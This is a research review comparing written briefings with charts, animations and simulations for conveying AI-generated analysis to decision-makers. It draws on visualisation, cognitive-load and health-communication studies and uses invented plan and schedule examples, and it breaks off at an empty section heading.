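# Simulations and visualisations versus written briefings for presenting AI-generated analysis: what decision-makers understand

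## The formats compared and the ways understanding is measured

Technical analysis usually reaches the people who must act on it as a written briefing, a short prose document that states findings, options and a recommendation. AI systems now do a growing share of this analysis, and they can present the result as a chart, an animation or a working simulation about as easily as a memo. Governments and companies now face the question of whether a decision-maker will understand a complicated plan better from a simulation than from a memo. In this report, a decision-maker is a person with authority over a plan who lacks the technical training to redo the analysis behind it. Research in psychology, data visualisation, medicine and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) bears on this question, because researchers in these fields have compared such formats for decades, though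 mostly without AI in mind.

Suppose an AI has analysed a plan that an official must approve or reject this afternoon. She can spend half an hour reading a two-page briefing or moving sliders in a simulation the AI built. Either way she depends on the AI for the analysis, so her oversight (her ability to notice if the analysis is wrong and to change what happens) matters as well as her understanding. Such cases may become common. Forethought's exploratory note *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) raises the possibility that people will need AI advice even to follow events if AI speeds up technological change.

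The example used throughout is an invented plan that saves a public agency 20 million in nine cases out of ten and loses 100 million in the tenth. The average result is a gain of 8 million (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100). The plan is awkward to present because the usual result and the average are both favourable, and the only bad result is rare. A memo's author can put the loss in the first line or in an annex. A simulation that draws one outcome at random per run may not show the loss at all. A person who runs it six times has a 53% chance (0.9 to the sixth power) of never seeing it.

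### The formats

The formats differ in who controls the pace and who decides what appears.

| Format | What it is | Who sets the pace | Who selects what appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written briefing | Short prose with findings, options and a recommendation | Reader, who can skip and reread | Writer |
| Static chart | A fixed picture of data that the reader cannot change | Reader | Designer |
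| Interactive graphic | A display the reader can filter, adjust or query, with or without a model behind it | Reader | Reader, from what the designer made available |
| Animation | A display that changes over time without the viewer's action | Designer, unless there is a pause button | Designer |
| Spatial display | A map, three-dimensional view or headset scene in which position carries information | Usually the viewer | Designer builds the scene, viewer chooses where to look |
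| Simulation | A model that computes outcomes from assumptions and can run again with different ones | User | Modeller picks the equations and the adjustable assumptions, user picks the values |

These categories overlap. A simulation can drive a map or an animation, and most charts contain a lot of text. *The Evolving Duet of Two Modalities* (2026), a survey of research on combining text with charts, cites experiments in which the wording of a caption changed the message readers took from the chart. An experiment on "charts versus text" therefore often compares two mixtures of formats.

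People also tend to confuse interactive graphics with simulations. Lackner, Bill and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-centered visualization of multistage cancer treatment trajectories*, built an interactive timeline of leukaemia treatment in which the user steps through the stages and opens details. The timeline computes nothing, and the user can find only what the designers put there. In the example in Google's *The Gemini app can now generate interactive simulations and models* (2026), by contrast, the user sets the moon's initial velocity and the strength of gravity and sees the resulting orbit. The user can therefore reach results that nobody looked at beforehand, which is the attraction of a simulation but also means that nobody has checked those results.

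Pace can affect understanding even when the content stays the same. In a 2011 experiment included in the review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, people saw survival chances as pictographs, grids of small icons that each stand for a number of patients. Those who saw four pictographs as two pairs, one after the other, read them more accurately than those who saw all four at once. The designer set that order, and readers given all four might not have split them into pairs on their own.

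Current AI products can generate most of these formats on request, and some choose the format themselves. According to Anthropic's *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations*, Claude decides when to draw a chart or diagram inside a reply. Wheatley (2026) reported in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* that ChatGPT has similarly chosen between text and interactive graphics since October 2026.

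### Tested comprehension

Tested comprehension is the share of factual or inferential questions about the material that a person answers correctly. This score depends heavily on which questions researchers ask. In *How to evaluate data visualizations across different levels of understanding*, Burns, Xiong and colleagues (2020) give the example of two bar charts that show the same COVID-19 data with the bars in a different order. They expect people to read single values equally well from both charts, but to conclude from one that cases are falling and from the other that cases are not falling everywhere. A test that asked only for single values would not detect this difference.

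Burns and colleagues propose asking questions at six levels, adapted from Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 classification of educational goals. Questions about the example plan at each level make a reasonable list of what a decision-maker should be able to answer before approving it.

| Level | Question about the plan | Good answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | How large is the loss in the bad case? | 100 million |
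| Comprehension | What is the main message? | Usually a modest saving, occasionally a loss five times as large |
| Application | What is the average result? | A gain of 8 million |
| Analysis | How does the average depend on the chance of the bad case? | It falls to zero if that chance is one in six instead of one in ten |
| Synthesis | What could happen if the agency approved five such plans, with independent risks? | A 41% chance that at least one of them loses 100 million |
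| Evaluation | Should the agency approve it, and why? | That depends on whether the agency can absorb the loss and on how good the evidence is for "one in ten" |

She should also ask what the "one in ten" is counting. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write patient decision aids, objects to statements such as "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because they don't say which group the figure refers to. It prefers statements that give a group and a period, such as "every year, 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes." For the plan, "one case in ten" might mean one in ten agencies that tried it, one year in ten, or one in ten runs of the AI's own model. If it means model runs, the figure is only as reliable as the model's assumptions, and the decision-maker needs to know which of them produces the loss.

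A good score at one level does not guarantee a good score at another. Burns and colleagues found few dependencies between levels in their three case studies. *Do Visualization Literacy Assessment Tests Account for High-Level Visualization Comprehension?* (2026) tested 80 people and found preliminary evidence that scores on a short chart-reading test did not account for how well they grasped a designer's intended message.

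Which format works better can depend on the task, so a study that tests only one task can mislead. *Beyond One Output* (2026) compared a graph with a plain list as ways of showing many answers from a language model. People judged more accurately from the graph which of two sets of answers was more varied (a mean difference of 0.12 in accuracy, with 36 participants). When they had to understand a single set, the list did better (by 0.057, with 26 participants).

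### Liking, self-report and calibration

Self-reported comprehension is how well people say they understood. It is easy to collect, and papers sometimes call it simply "comprehension". *A Mobile Application Front-End for Presenting Explainable AI Results* (2026) gives a "user comprehension" score of 4.31 out of 5 for a diabetes-risk app, but this is the average of 12 people's opinions on things like the clarity of a bar chart and the simplicity of the language. They may well have understood their risk, but the score doesn't measure that. Preference is even less direct evidence of understanding. Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2025), in *Generative UI*, evaluated interactive pages written by Google's AI by asking people which output they preferred.

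An agency that collects only ratings could replace its memos with simulations that its managers understand less well, as an invented example shows. The agency randomly assigns 200 managers to a memo or a simulation of the example plan, then asks them ten questions. The simulation group enjoys the session more (4.5 out of 5 against 3.4) and reports better understanding (4.3 against 3.7), but it gets 60% of the test right, while the memo group gets 75%. Many of the simulation's users run it five or six times, see only savings, and conclude that the loss is a remote possibility. The simulation group is also more confident in its answers, at 85% on average against 78% for the memo group.

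Real results are usually less stark. Lackner and colleagues gave 112 people one of three timelines of the same cancer treatment and measured accuracy, confidence and overall rating separately. People answered 87% of questions correctly with a redesigned static timeline, 82% with the original and 81% with the interactive version, which was also the slowest to use. The overall ratings did not differ significantly, so the better design could not have been identified from ratings alone. Participants were less confident with the interactive version, so unlike the invented managers, they had some sense that their answers were less reliable.

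Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. In the invented example, the simulation group is overconfident by 25 percentage points and the memo group by 3. Calibration does not measure comprehension, because a person who is 50% sure of every answer and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated but understands the plan poorly. A common way to score calibration is the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%.

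Studies of reading more often measure whether people can tell which texts they understood better. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* calls this relative accuracy and distinguishes it from calibration. Participants usually read several texts, rate their comprehension of each and then take a test. Leaving out ties, the researcher counts the pairs of texts in which the one rated higher also had the higher test score, subtracts the pairs in which it had the lower score, and divides by the total number of untied pairs. The result, called gamma, ranges from −1 to 1 and averages only about 0.25 to 0.27 across studies, which means that people order about 63 of every 100 pairs correctly, compared with 50 by guessing.

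People can judge their own understanding more accurately if they write down keywords some time after reading, before they rate it. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* cites work in which adults who did this reached a gamma of about 0.70 between their ratings and their test scores. An office could easily copy the procedure, but the evidence comes from texts and may not hold for simulations.

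Familiarity with a topic may not prevent misunderstanding. *ReLay* (2026) tested 50 people on human-written summaries of research and on interactive AI-written ones, and those more familiar with a topic tended to score lower on both. The paper suggests overconfidence as a possible reason. The evidence for this association is weak because it came from one of several statistical tests, with no correction for multiple comparisons.

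Charts can also raise confidence by themselves. Participants interviewed for *UncertaintyVis* (2026), a study of software that turns text into charts, described feeling surer with a chart whether or not their accuracy improved, and one used the charts to double-check an interpretation of the text. Such a check can catch a misreading. It cannot catch an error in the text, because the software drew the chart from that same text. (Another participant distrusted the charts altogether and wanted the exact figures.)

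### Decision quality and planted errors

Decision quality is how well a choice fits the facts and the decision-maker's own aims. The outcome is a poor guide to it. The example plan pays off nine times in ten, even for an agency that should have refused it because the loss would have bankrupted it. Researchers therefore have to define a good choice beforehand, by setting the payoffs themselves or by asking people what they value. Many health studies measure intentions instead. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results*, a review, describes two studies in which people who saw near-normal results as numbers were more likely to want to contact their doctor than people who saw them on a horizontal line. Which format led to better decisions depends on whether those people needed to contact their doctor.

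The measure closest to oversight is error detection, in which researchers plant a mistake in the material and count how many people notice it. They also need to count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Reading researchers have long used a version of this task, with contradictions in a text as the errors. *Development of Children's monitoring and control when learning from texts* notes that monitoring one's own comprehension while reading remains difficult even for adults.

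The type of error researchers plant matters as much as the format. If a memo gives a 90% chance of saving and a 20% chance of loss, a careful reader can catch the contradiction. If the AI put the loss at 100 million when similar plans have lost 300 million, only someone with outside knowledge will object. If a coding fault makes the simulation draw the bad case one time in a hundred, the fault isn't visible on the screen, and a user would have to run the simulation many times and count the bad cases to suspect it.

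### What each kind of study can show

A randomised comparison assigns people to formats by chance, so the groups differ on average only in what they saw, and a difference in scores too large to be luck must come from the presentation. A before-and-after study tests the same people before and after they see something. It can show that they learned, but without a comparison group it cannot show that a memo would have taught them less, or rule out that they improved through practice at the test. A case report describes one use, such as a ministry planning its flood defences with a simulation. It can show that the approach is feasible and reveal problems nobody thought to test for, but it does not measure the effect, and people write up successes more readily than failures. Weaker designs are common in this field. In the review *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to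 managers and the population*, 28.8% of the sources were descriptive studies and 13.8% were case studies.

The two main randomised designs are the parallel trial, in which each person sees one format, and the crossover trial, in which each person sees both in turn. A crossover trial removes differences between people from the comparison, but seeing the first format can affect how people respond to the second. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* ran one trial of each kind on summaries of medical evidence and found no difference in comprehension between positive and negative wording. With 91 participants and four questions, it could easily have missed a small difference.

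Even well-run trials compare complete designs rather than single features, as Lackner and colleagues say of their own. In *ReLay*, the interactive summaries were shorter than the static ones and had a different author, so a difference between the two conditions need not come from interactivity. Lackner and colleagues recruited volunteers online through personal networks and social media, and these volunteers had no diagnosis or budget at stake. No experiment yet appears to have given real decision-makers an AI-generated analysis, as a simulation or as a written briefing, and tested what they understood. The evidence comes from students, patients, online volunteers and machine operators, and how much of it applies to a minister has to be argued case by case.

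## Theories of why a picture or a simulation should help, and when it should not

There are no experiments on real decision-makers to go by, so predictions about how a minister would cope with a simulation rest partly on theory. Four theories are most relevant. They were developed using pulleys, bank balances and school algebra rather than government plans, but all four explain the benefit of a format by the mental work it saves, and that work can be counted for a government plan too.

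### Why a diagram can save work

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguished two ways in which presentations can be equivalent. Two presentations are informationally equivalent if a reader could infer the same things from each. They are also computationally equivalent if the inferences that are quick and easy from either one are quick and easy from the other. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally but not computationally equivalent, because a smooth curve or a sudden jump is obvious in the graph and hard to spot in the table.

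Larkin and Simon divided the use of a presentation into search (finding the relevant facts), recognition (seeing that they match something one knows how to use) and inference (drawing the conclusion). Sentences come in a sequence, so related facts may be far apart, whereas a diagram can put them side by side. Larkin and Simon wrote out a physics problem with three pulleys and two weights as a list of formal statements, then made a second version that gave each object a location, as in a drawing. Both versions took seven inferences to solve. A simple search procedure had to consider 138 items with the list, but with locations it never had more than two neighbouring places to try. In a geometry proof, the saving came mostly from recognition, since people can see angles and triangles in the diagram that aren't mentioned in the text of the problem.

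These counts come from a model of a reader, not from people. The model also has the relevant physics built in, and Larkin and Simon concluded that diagrams help only those who know how to use them. One of their examples is a graph of supply and demand before and after a tax on the manufacturer. Someone who has learned to read such graphs can see at once that the price rises by less than the tax, but an official who hasn't will see only crossing lines. Some diagrams also fail to put the right facts next to each other, and these may save no work even for an expert.

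### A plan of twelve tasks

Suppose that the example plan, which usually saves 20 million, is to replace the agency's payment system. A briefing might describe the schedule like this:

> (1) The agency appoints a team in weeks 1–2. (2) The team then writes the requirements in weeks 3–5. (3) It also audits the old payment records in weeks 3–6. (4) Once the requirements are written, the team chooses a supplier in weeks 6–9. (5) Trainers use the same requirements to write a course in weeks 6–13. (6) After the audit, clerks correct the records in weeks 7–11. (7) The chosen supplier builds the system in weeks 10–15. (8) The supplier also installs terminals in weeks 10–11. (9) Once the system works and the records are correct, clerks load the records in weeks 16–17. (10) Once the course and the terminals are ready, staff take the training in weeks 14–15. (11) After the loading and the training,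 one office runs a pilot in weeks 18–20. (12) After the pilot, every office switches over in week 21.

The same plan as a network, with the weeks in brackets and time running from left to right:

```
1 [1-2] -+- 3 [3-6] --- 6 [7-11] --------------+- 9 [16-17] -+- 11 [18-20] - 12 [21]
         |                                     |             |
         +- 2 [3-5] -+- 4 [6-9] -+- 7 [10-15] -+             |
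                     |           |                           |
                     |           +- 8 [10-11] -+- 10 [14-15]-+
                     |                         |
                     +- 5 [6-13] --------------+
```

If task 4, choosing the supplier, takes two weeks longer and ends in week 11, the reader has to work out which other tasks slip. In both formats, a task slips if something it depends on now ends in or after the week the task should start.

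In the network, the reader follows six links (4 to 7, 4 to 8, 7 to 9, 8 to 10, 9 to 11 and 11 to 12) and compares two week numbers at the end of each. Tasks 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12 slip by two weeks. The training doesn't, because the terminals will be ready in week 13 and the training starts in week 14.

A reader of the prose makes the same six comparisons, but she has to find the tasks first. If she searches as mechanically as Larkin and Simon's model, she checks the other eleven sentences for anything that waits for the supplier, then does the same for each task that turns out to be late. That makes six searches of eleven sentences, or 66 checks, compared with following six links in the network.

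A sensible reader needs fewer than 66 checks. No task waits for one that comes later in the text, so she can skip the earlier sentences each time and make only 21. She needs only eight if she reads sentences 5 to 12 once and remembers each late task and its new end week, though by the last sentence she has five such tasks to remember. A good writer can spare her the search with one sentence: "If choosing the supplier takes two weeks longer, the switch-over moves to week 23." That sentence is better than the network for this question, but it doesn't help if the audit runs late instead.

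### Matching the format to the question

Iris Vessey proposed cognitive fit theory in 1991, after many experiments had failed to settle when graphs work better than tables. According to the theory, graphs suit spatial questions, which are about relations in the data, and tables suit symbolic questions, which are about particular values. TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory* quotes Vessey's explanation that when format and task match, people have "no need to transform the mental representation" before answering. For the payment system, "what slips?" is a spatial question and "in which week does the pilot start?" is a symbolic one.

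In *Cognitive Fit*, Vessey and Galletta (1991) tested this on 128 MBA students and found a marked benefit for symbolic questions. They advised designers to study the tasks managers face rather than cater to each manager's preferred format, because they expected that to make little difference.

Cognitive fit is hard to apply to anything more complicated. *Decision making with visualizations*, a review covering several disciplines, found no clear way to predict whether a display fits a task, beyond the broad spatial and symbolic classes. This is a serious weakness, because it makes it tempting to wait for an experiment's results and then declare that the winning format was the one that fitted. The review also reports evidence that people use working memory (the limited store in which they hold and process information) to overcome a mismatch between display and task, so a bad match should most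 hurt people with less working memory.

Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, add that the evidence comes from simple look-up tasks and that the theory leaves out differences between people and the size of what they have to read. Size mattered in their own experiment, where participants used a short decision tree, a complete tree or a risk table to learn to classify vehicles approaching a checkpoint. All three gave identical answers. Both trees are spatial, but people learned the short one faster and applied it more accurately than the complete one. A network of 200 tasks might likewise be the right type of picture for an official's question but too large for her to use.

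### Moving pictures and limited memory

Tversky, Morrison and Betrancourt (2002), in *Animation*, proposed two conditions for a good graphic. The congruence principle is that the graphic's structure and content should correspond to those of the idea the viewer is meant to form. For instance, people think of a route as a series of turns, so a sketch of the turns is enough even if the angles are wrong. The apprehension principle is that the viewer must be able to perceive and understand the graphic readily and accurately.

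Animation often fails on apprehension, though it seems ideal on congruence because it uses change to show change. Tversky and colleagues point out that painters got the legs of galloping horses wrong for generations because the legs move too fast to see properly. They also argue that people often think of a continuous event as a few separate steps, in which case a row of still pictures matches the idea better. They expect animation to help show continuous change and fine timing among the parts of a system, though even there a clever static diagram may do as well. They restrict these conclusions to teaching people how complex systems work.

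If an animation showed the late supplier's effect as five bars sliding to the right, a viewer would notice the movement but might miss which bars moved or how far. A static chart of the old and new positions would let her study both for as long as she liked. She wouldn't need to see the movement itself, since the answer is a list of five tasks and their new dates.

Cognitive load theory gives a reason why animations are hard to follow. It holds that working memory can handle very little new information at a time, and that the load depends on how many elements a person has to consider together. In *The Relationship Between Cognitive Offloading and the Transient Information Effect*, Chen, Allen and colleagues (2026) count 11 elements for a beginner solving (a + b)/c = d for a, not including the rules of algebra, but only one for an experienced mathematician, who remembers the whole problem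 as a unit. Part of the load comes from the material itself and part from its presentation. Information that disappears too soon adds to the second part, because learners may have to process what is on the screen while trying to remember what has gone (Ayres and Paas, 2007).

The theory therefore predicts that an animated plan will cause more trouble for an official who is new to it than for the engineer who wrote it. However, *Reducing the transience effect of animations* (2023), a study of how children learn hand procedures, suggests that a long series of stills may tax memory at least as much as an animation, because the viewer has to infer what happens between them.

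It also matters whether the official can look back at the material while she decides. Chen and colleagues note that students generally have to take a test without the material. An official can keep a briefing on her desk and write the new dates in the margin instead of memorising them. If she sees an animation once in a meeting, she has to rely more on memory, as the students do.

Tversky and colleagues thought that control over speed, replay and zoom might be the key to making animations work, but said that nobody had yet done the proper experiments. Controls also take up attention, because the user has to decide what to press and then work out what changed. *Cognitive load, prior knowledge, and sustained learning intention*, a study of people learning about traditional Chinese culture with generative AI, found that those who perceived the system as more interactive had higher cognitive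 load, the opposite of what the researchers expected. It is unclear which caused which, because people who found the material hard may have asked more questions and so perceived the system as more interactive.

Predictions from classroom research may not hold for charts. *Bridging Educational Theories of Cognitive Load to Visualization Design and Evaluation* tested the advice to present material in segments. It compared showing a data visualisation whole with showing it in three successive parts. Most people preferred the parts, but reported mental effort was not significantly lower.

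### What a simulation adds

None of the four theories was about models that the user runs, but it is fairly clear how to extend them. A diagram reduces search and leaves the inferences to the reader. A simulation makes the inferences as well. The official sets task 4 to six weeks instead of four and reads off the new switch-over date, week 23, without following a single link. (Repeated runs may also teach people about odds through experience, which is outside these theories.)

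She still has to decide which settings to try. If she delays each of the twelve tasks by two weeks in turn, the switch-over stays at week 21 when the late task is 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, and moves to week 23 for the other seven. She might reasonably conclude that those five tasks are safe to delay. But if the trainers finish the course two weeks late (task 5) and the training itself also takes two weeks longer (task 10), the switch-over moves to week 23. She will not find this by changing one slider at a time, but she could learn it from one sentence in a briefing, if the writer had thought of it.

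A simulation can also give the right answer without the explanation. A forecast of "week 23" looks the same whether the supplier, the requirements or the pilot caused the delay. To understand why the date moved and what to do about it, the decision-maker needs either the project network on the screen or a sentence that traces the delay to its cause.

### What sentences do better

Suppose the official asks why the plan includes an audit of the old records. The network shows only that the audit exists, when it happens and which tasks depend on it. A written briefing can include the explanation: "We audit the records because the last system change sent money to 900 closed accounts. If the auditors have already certified the records this year, we can skip the audit, except for pensions." These two sentences give a reason, a condition and an exception. Someone could print them next to the box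 for task 3, but the official would still be getting the explanation from text.

Larkin and Simon distinguish diagrams, which make spatial relations explicit, from sentences, which can preserve other kinds of relations, such as logical order. Tversky and colleagues observe that pictures of non-spatial things depend on metaphor, such as using distance to represent time, cost or preference. That works for quantities and sequences, but there is no familiar way to draw a condition such as "unless".

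Diagrams also have a less obvious difficulty with showing negation. The network has no link from installing the terminals (task 8) to loading the records (task 9), which could mean that the analyst checked and found no dependence, or that nobody checked. A writer can remove the ambiguity in one sentence: "The loading does not need the terminals, and the supplier has confirmed this." This matters for oversight because an AI that overlooked a dependence would draw the same network as one that had ruled it out.

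Simulations can also hide assumptions. Users can see the ones that have sliders, but if the model also assumes that a supplier has enough engineers, and nobody made that adjustable, the assumption appears nowhere on the screen. Written briefings omit assumptions too, but a reader can ask for a list of them, which is most naturally presented as text.

Pictures have the advantage over text when there are many things to compare. Hearst notes in *Show It or Tell It?* that one sentence can compare only a few items, while a visualisation can compare dozens, hundreds or thousands.

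### Combining text and pictures

The prevailing view in *The Evolving Duet of Two Modalities*, which covers 98 papers, is that it makes sense to use both text and pictures if they are good at different things. The theory these papers cite most often for this view is the split-attention effect. Readers who have to look back and forth between a diagram and separate text spend effort putting the two together, and placing the words on the diagram saves that effort. For the payment system, this means writing "two weeks' delay here moves the switch-over to week 23" beside task 4 rather than in a paragraph on the next page.

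How people process words and images together is much less certain. Hearst describes one theory that they go through separate mental channels, another that text adds cues that help people remember, and a third that the two together overload the reader. Together the theories allow for almost any result, and Hearst sees no consensus on which is right.

Twenty-three of the papers in the survey reported original studies, and most of these found benefits from using text or integrating it with the visualisation, especially for comprehension and memory. One exception was an eye-tracking study by Ottley and colleagues, in which people who had text and a visualisation together did not integrate the information well. Only a few of the studies included a version with text alone, so the evidence for adding words to a chart is stronger than the evidence for adding a chart to a good briefing. The survey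 also searched for work on text in visualisation, which was probably done by researchers who already thought that text mattered.

### What the theories predict

The table below applies the theories to the payment system, assuming each format contains the facts needed for an answer. The simulation column extends the theories beyond their published versions. An interactive graphic should do about as well as the corresponding static chart once the user has found the right view, though finding it takes some time and attention. *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making* (Dennis and Carte, 1998) extended cognitive fit to maps and found that they helped when the answer depended on which areas were next to each other.

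| Question | Written briefing | Static chart or network | Animation | Simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In which week does the pilot start? | Good, though a table is quicker | Good only if it prints the number | Poor, because the number disappears | Good if the screen prints the number |
| Which tasks take longest? | Slow | Good | Poor without a pause button | No better than a chart |
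| What slips if task 4 is two weeks late? | Slow, unless the writer foresaw the question | Good for someone who can read a network | Poor, because several tasks move at once | Good for the new dates, poor for the cause unless the links are visible |
| What if two tasks run late together? | Good only for pairs the writer chose | Possible, with some arithmetic | Good at most for the pair the designer chose | Good if the user tries that pair |
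| How does a queue of payments build up on the day of the switch-over? | Poor | Good if a few stages capture it | Good if slow and simple | Good if the user controls the speed |
| Why is the audit there, and what did the analyst assume or rule out? | Good | Poor without added text | Poor without narration | Poor without added text, because many assumptions have no slider |

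## Experiments comparing text, charts, video, interaction and animation

Researchers in medicine, journalism and climate communication have tested most of these formats on members of the public. The participants usually spent a few minutes with the material and had little or no stake in it. A minister has more reason to concentrate and can ask for help, but she also has more to read. The results are therefore most useful to her when an experiment suggests why a format helped or hindered understanding, and the same reason would apply to her.

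### Text against static charts

*Effect of different visual presentations on the public's comprehension of prognostic information* (Abukmail, Bakhit and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised trials with Australian adults. In the first, 417 people read how quickly middle-ear infections clear up in children with and without antibiotics. In the second, 433 people read about recovery from tennis elbow after waiting, physiotherapy or a steroid injection. Each person saw the figures as text, a bar graph, a line graph or a pictograph, and answered six questions with the material still on the screen. Some questions asked for a single number, others for a comparison or the overall message.

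| Format | Ear infection (mean score out of 6) | Tennis elbow (mean score out of 6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 3.71 | 3.74 |
| Bar graph | 3.79 | 3.95 |
| Line graph | 3.81 | 3.96 |
| Pictograph | 4.25 | 4.23 |

Abukmail and colleagues concluded that no graph outperformed text. Because each trial compared three graphs with text, they required stronger evidence than usual (p < 0.016 instead of 0.05), and the pictograph did not meet that threshold after they adjusted for age, education and health literacy. But its adjusted advantage over text was similar in both trials, at 0.40 and 0.38 points. Averaging the two gives 0.39, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.65. This slightly favours the pictograph because it singles out the best of three graphs after the fact, but a small real benefit seems more likely than none. That benefit would be 6 or 7% of the marks. For the example plan,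 a pictograph would be ten icons with one of them red, which takes almost no effort to add to a briefing.

The format made no clear difference to what people said they would do. Across the first trial, the share who said they would give a child antibiotics rose from 65% to 72% after people read the figures, and their most common reason was that they believed antibiotics work.

Buljan and colleagues (2018) compared infographics with plain-language text in three trials, one each with students, health consumers and doctors (*No difference in knowledge obtained from infographic or plain language summary of a Cochrane systematic review*). Each person got the findings of the same medical review in one of the two formats, and knowledge scores did not differ between formats in any trial.

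These results are weaker evidence against charts than they seem. According to the theories, a chart helps by saving the reader from searching, and there is little to search for in a short text with a handful of numbers. The trials show that a chart is unnecessary for a few figures in clear prose, but we can't infer from them how people would cope with a paragraph that compared 60 regions.

### Why video beats ordinary documents

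At first sight, video has a much larger advantage. In *The effectiveness of visual-based interventions on health literacy in health care*, Galmarini, Marciano and Schulz (2024) reviewed 28 studies of visual health materials, 20 of which used video alone, and pooled five that compared a video with written information. People who watched a video scored 0.65 standard deviations higher on average (95% interval 0.48 to 0.82), so a typical viewer understood more than about 74% of readers did.

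Most of the 28 studies were about informed consent, where the usual document is a form or an information sheet. About half of the participants whose education the studies reported had not finished high school. One reason Galmarini and colleagues give for the result is that videos spare such people the effort of reading, which would be less of a benefit to a minister.

A trial that compares a consent video with the old form can't separate the effect of the medium from the effect of the wording. Someone who makes a video has to write a new script, and will probably leave out the legal qualifications and explain the difficult words, so patients who watch it get a better text as well as a different medium.

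Bredbenner and Simon (2019), in *Video abstracts and plain language summaries are more effective than graphical abstracts*, came close to separating the effect of format from the effect of wording. They wrote a plain-language summary, a little over 400 words long, for each of two research papers on HIV. They then used the same summary to narrate a video of whiteboard drawings lasting under three minutes. One group read the summary and another watched the video. A third saw a graphical abstract (a single picture of the main finding, with hardly any words), and a fourth read the journal's published abstract. In total, 538 people took part.

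People scored about equally well on a six-question quiz whether they watched the videos or read the plain-language summaries. In one comparison, people with science-related jobs had a median score of 5 with the summary and 4 with the video. Where formats differed significantly, the video and the plain-language summary did better than the published abstract or the graphical abstract. The published abstracts had a reading level of about 16 years of schooling, and the summaries about 10.

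Much of video's advantage over ordinary documents therefore probably comes from the script. Confirming this would require testing a video that reads the original abstract aloud, which this experiment did not do. The quiz could also easily have missed small differences between the formats. One question asked which virus the research was about and the other five were true or false, so a person who remembered "HIV" and guessed the rest would average 3.5 out of six. Many of the participants were scientists, recruited through social media and science organisations.

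The practical lesson for a government office is to fix the text first. If an official understands a three-minute video but not the 40-page project document behind it, the office could try putting the video's script at the top of the document. According to *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, people found plain-language summaries of medical reviews more reliable and easier to understand than the original summaries, although this finding is about their perceptions.

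Galmarini and colleagues also compared videos with a conversation with a doctor. Videos scored 0.36 standard deviations higher, but the interval ran from −0.06 to 0.77 and results varied widely across the six studies, so the true difference could be zero or quite large. A doctor can see that a patient is confused and try another explanation. Officials are often briefed by someone who can do the same, but few experiments on documents and videos include such a person.

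### Sliders against four fixed scenarios

*Are interactive web-tools for environmental scenario visualization worth the effort?* (Xexakis and Trutnevyte, 2019) reports the experiment closest to the choice between a simulation and a briefing. The researchers randomly assigned 313 people from German-speaking Switzerland to one of two websites about the country's electricity supply in 2035. They excluded anyone who worked or studied in the energy sector.

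The first website had 13 sliders, one for each way of meeting demand, such as solar power, nuclear power, imports and saving electricity. Users had to reach a total of 70 terawatt-hours a year. Whenever they moved a slider, seven thermometers showed the effects on things like the climate, air pollution, accidents and cost. The model behind it only added up the contributions and their impacts. The second website showed four finished scenarios, each with a title and a very short description.

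The four scenarios were screenshots of the slider tool, so both groups saw the same graphics. The experiment therefore compares letting people build any scenario with showing them a few that an expert has chosen and labelled, rather than comparing pictures with prose.

Participants then judged whether seven statements were true or false, or said they didn't know. They could consult the website while answering. One statement was that electricity supply has a low impact on local air pollution "in any scenario".

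| Result | Four fixed scenarios | Sliders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers (out of 7) | 4.03 | 3.54 |
| Wrong answers | 1.57 | 2.10 |
| "Don't know" | 1.41 | 1.36 |
| Self-reported comprehension (6 to 42) | 26.6 | 25.9 |
| Self-reported engagement (7 to 49) | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Average time on the website | 5 min 39 s | 6 min 6 s |

Half a question is a large gap here because people can get many true-or-false questions right by luck. If everyone had guessed on the questions they answered, both groups would have had about 2.8 correct. The fixed-scenario group scored 1.25 above that and the slider group 0.72 above it, so by this measure the sliders reduced what people learned by over 40%.

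The slider group gave more wrong answers than the other group but did not say "don't know" more often. It also rated its understanding about as highly (the small difference in the table could be chance). Its members apparently did not realise they had missed anything. This is worrying for oversight, because an official who does not know she is confused may not ask for help.

Xexakis and Trutnevyte think the sliders took more mental effort than the fixed scenarios. A reader of the fixed scenarios can check a statement about air pollution "in any scenario" by comparing four pictures. A slider user has to think of a scenario that might refute the statement, build it without missing the 70 terawatt-hour target, and read the right thermometer while the other six are also moving. The slider users had six minutes and, even with only three positions for each slider, about 1.6 million combinations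 to choose from, although many of them would miss the target.

People who spent longer on either website scored higher, which could mean that practice helps or that more interested people spend longer. Xexakis and Trutnevyte note that in some studies where interactive tools seemed to work well, the participants had studied the subject for hours beforehand. Xexakis and Trutnevyte did not record which sliders people moved, so it isn't known whether the slider group searched badly or hardly searched at all.

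Readers of the fixed scenarios depended on the researchers to choose them well, a disadvantage that the quiz could not measure. The researchers had deliberately chosen scenarios with different technologies and impacts. If all four had been clean, readers would naturally have concluded that air pollution is always low, and they could not have discovered the mistake. Someone using the sliders could have turned up the gas power and seen the thermometer rise. Xexakis and Trutnevyte suggest showing people a few varied examples before they build their own, though their experiment didn't test this combination. It seems sensible for an AI's analysis too, since the official could use the sliders to look for a case that the AI left out.

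### Other experiments on interaction

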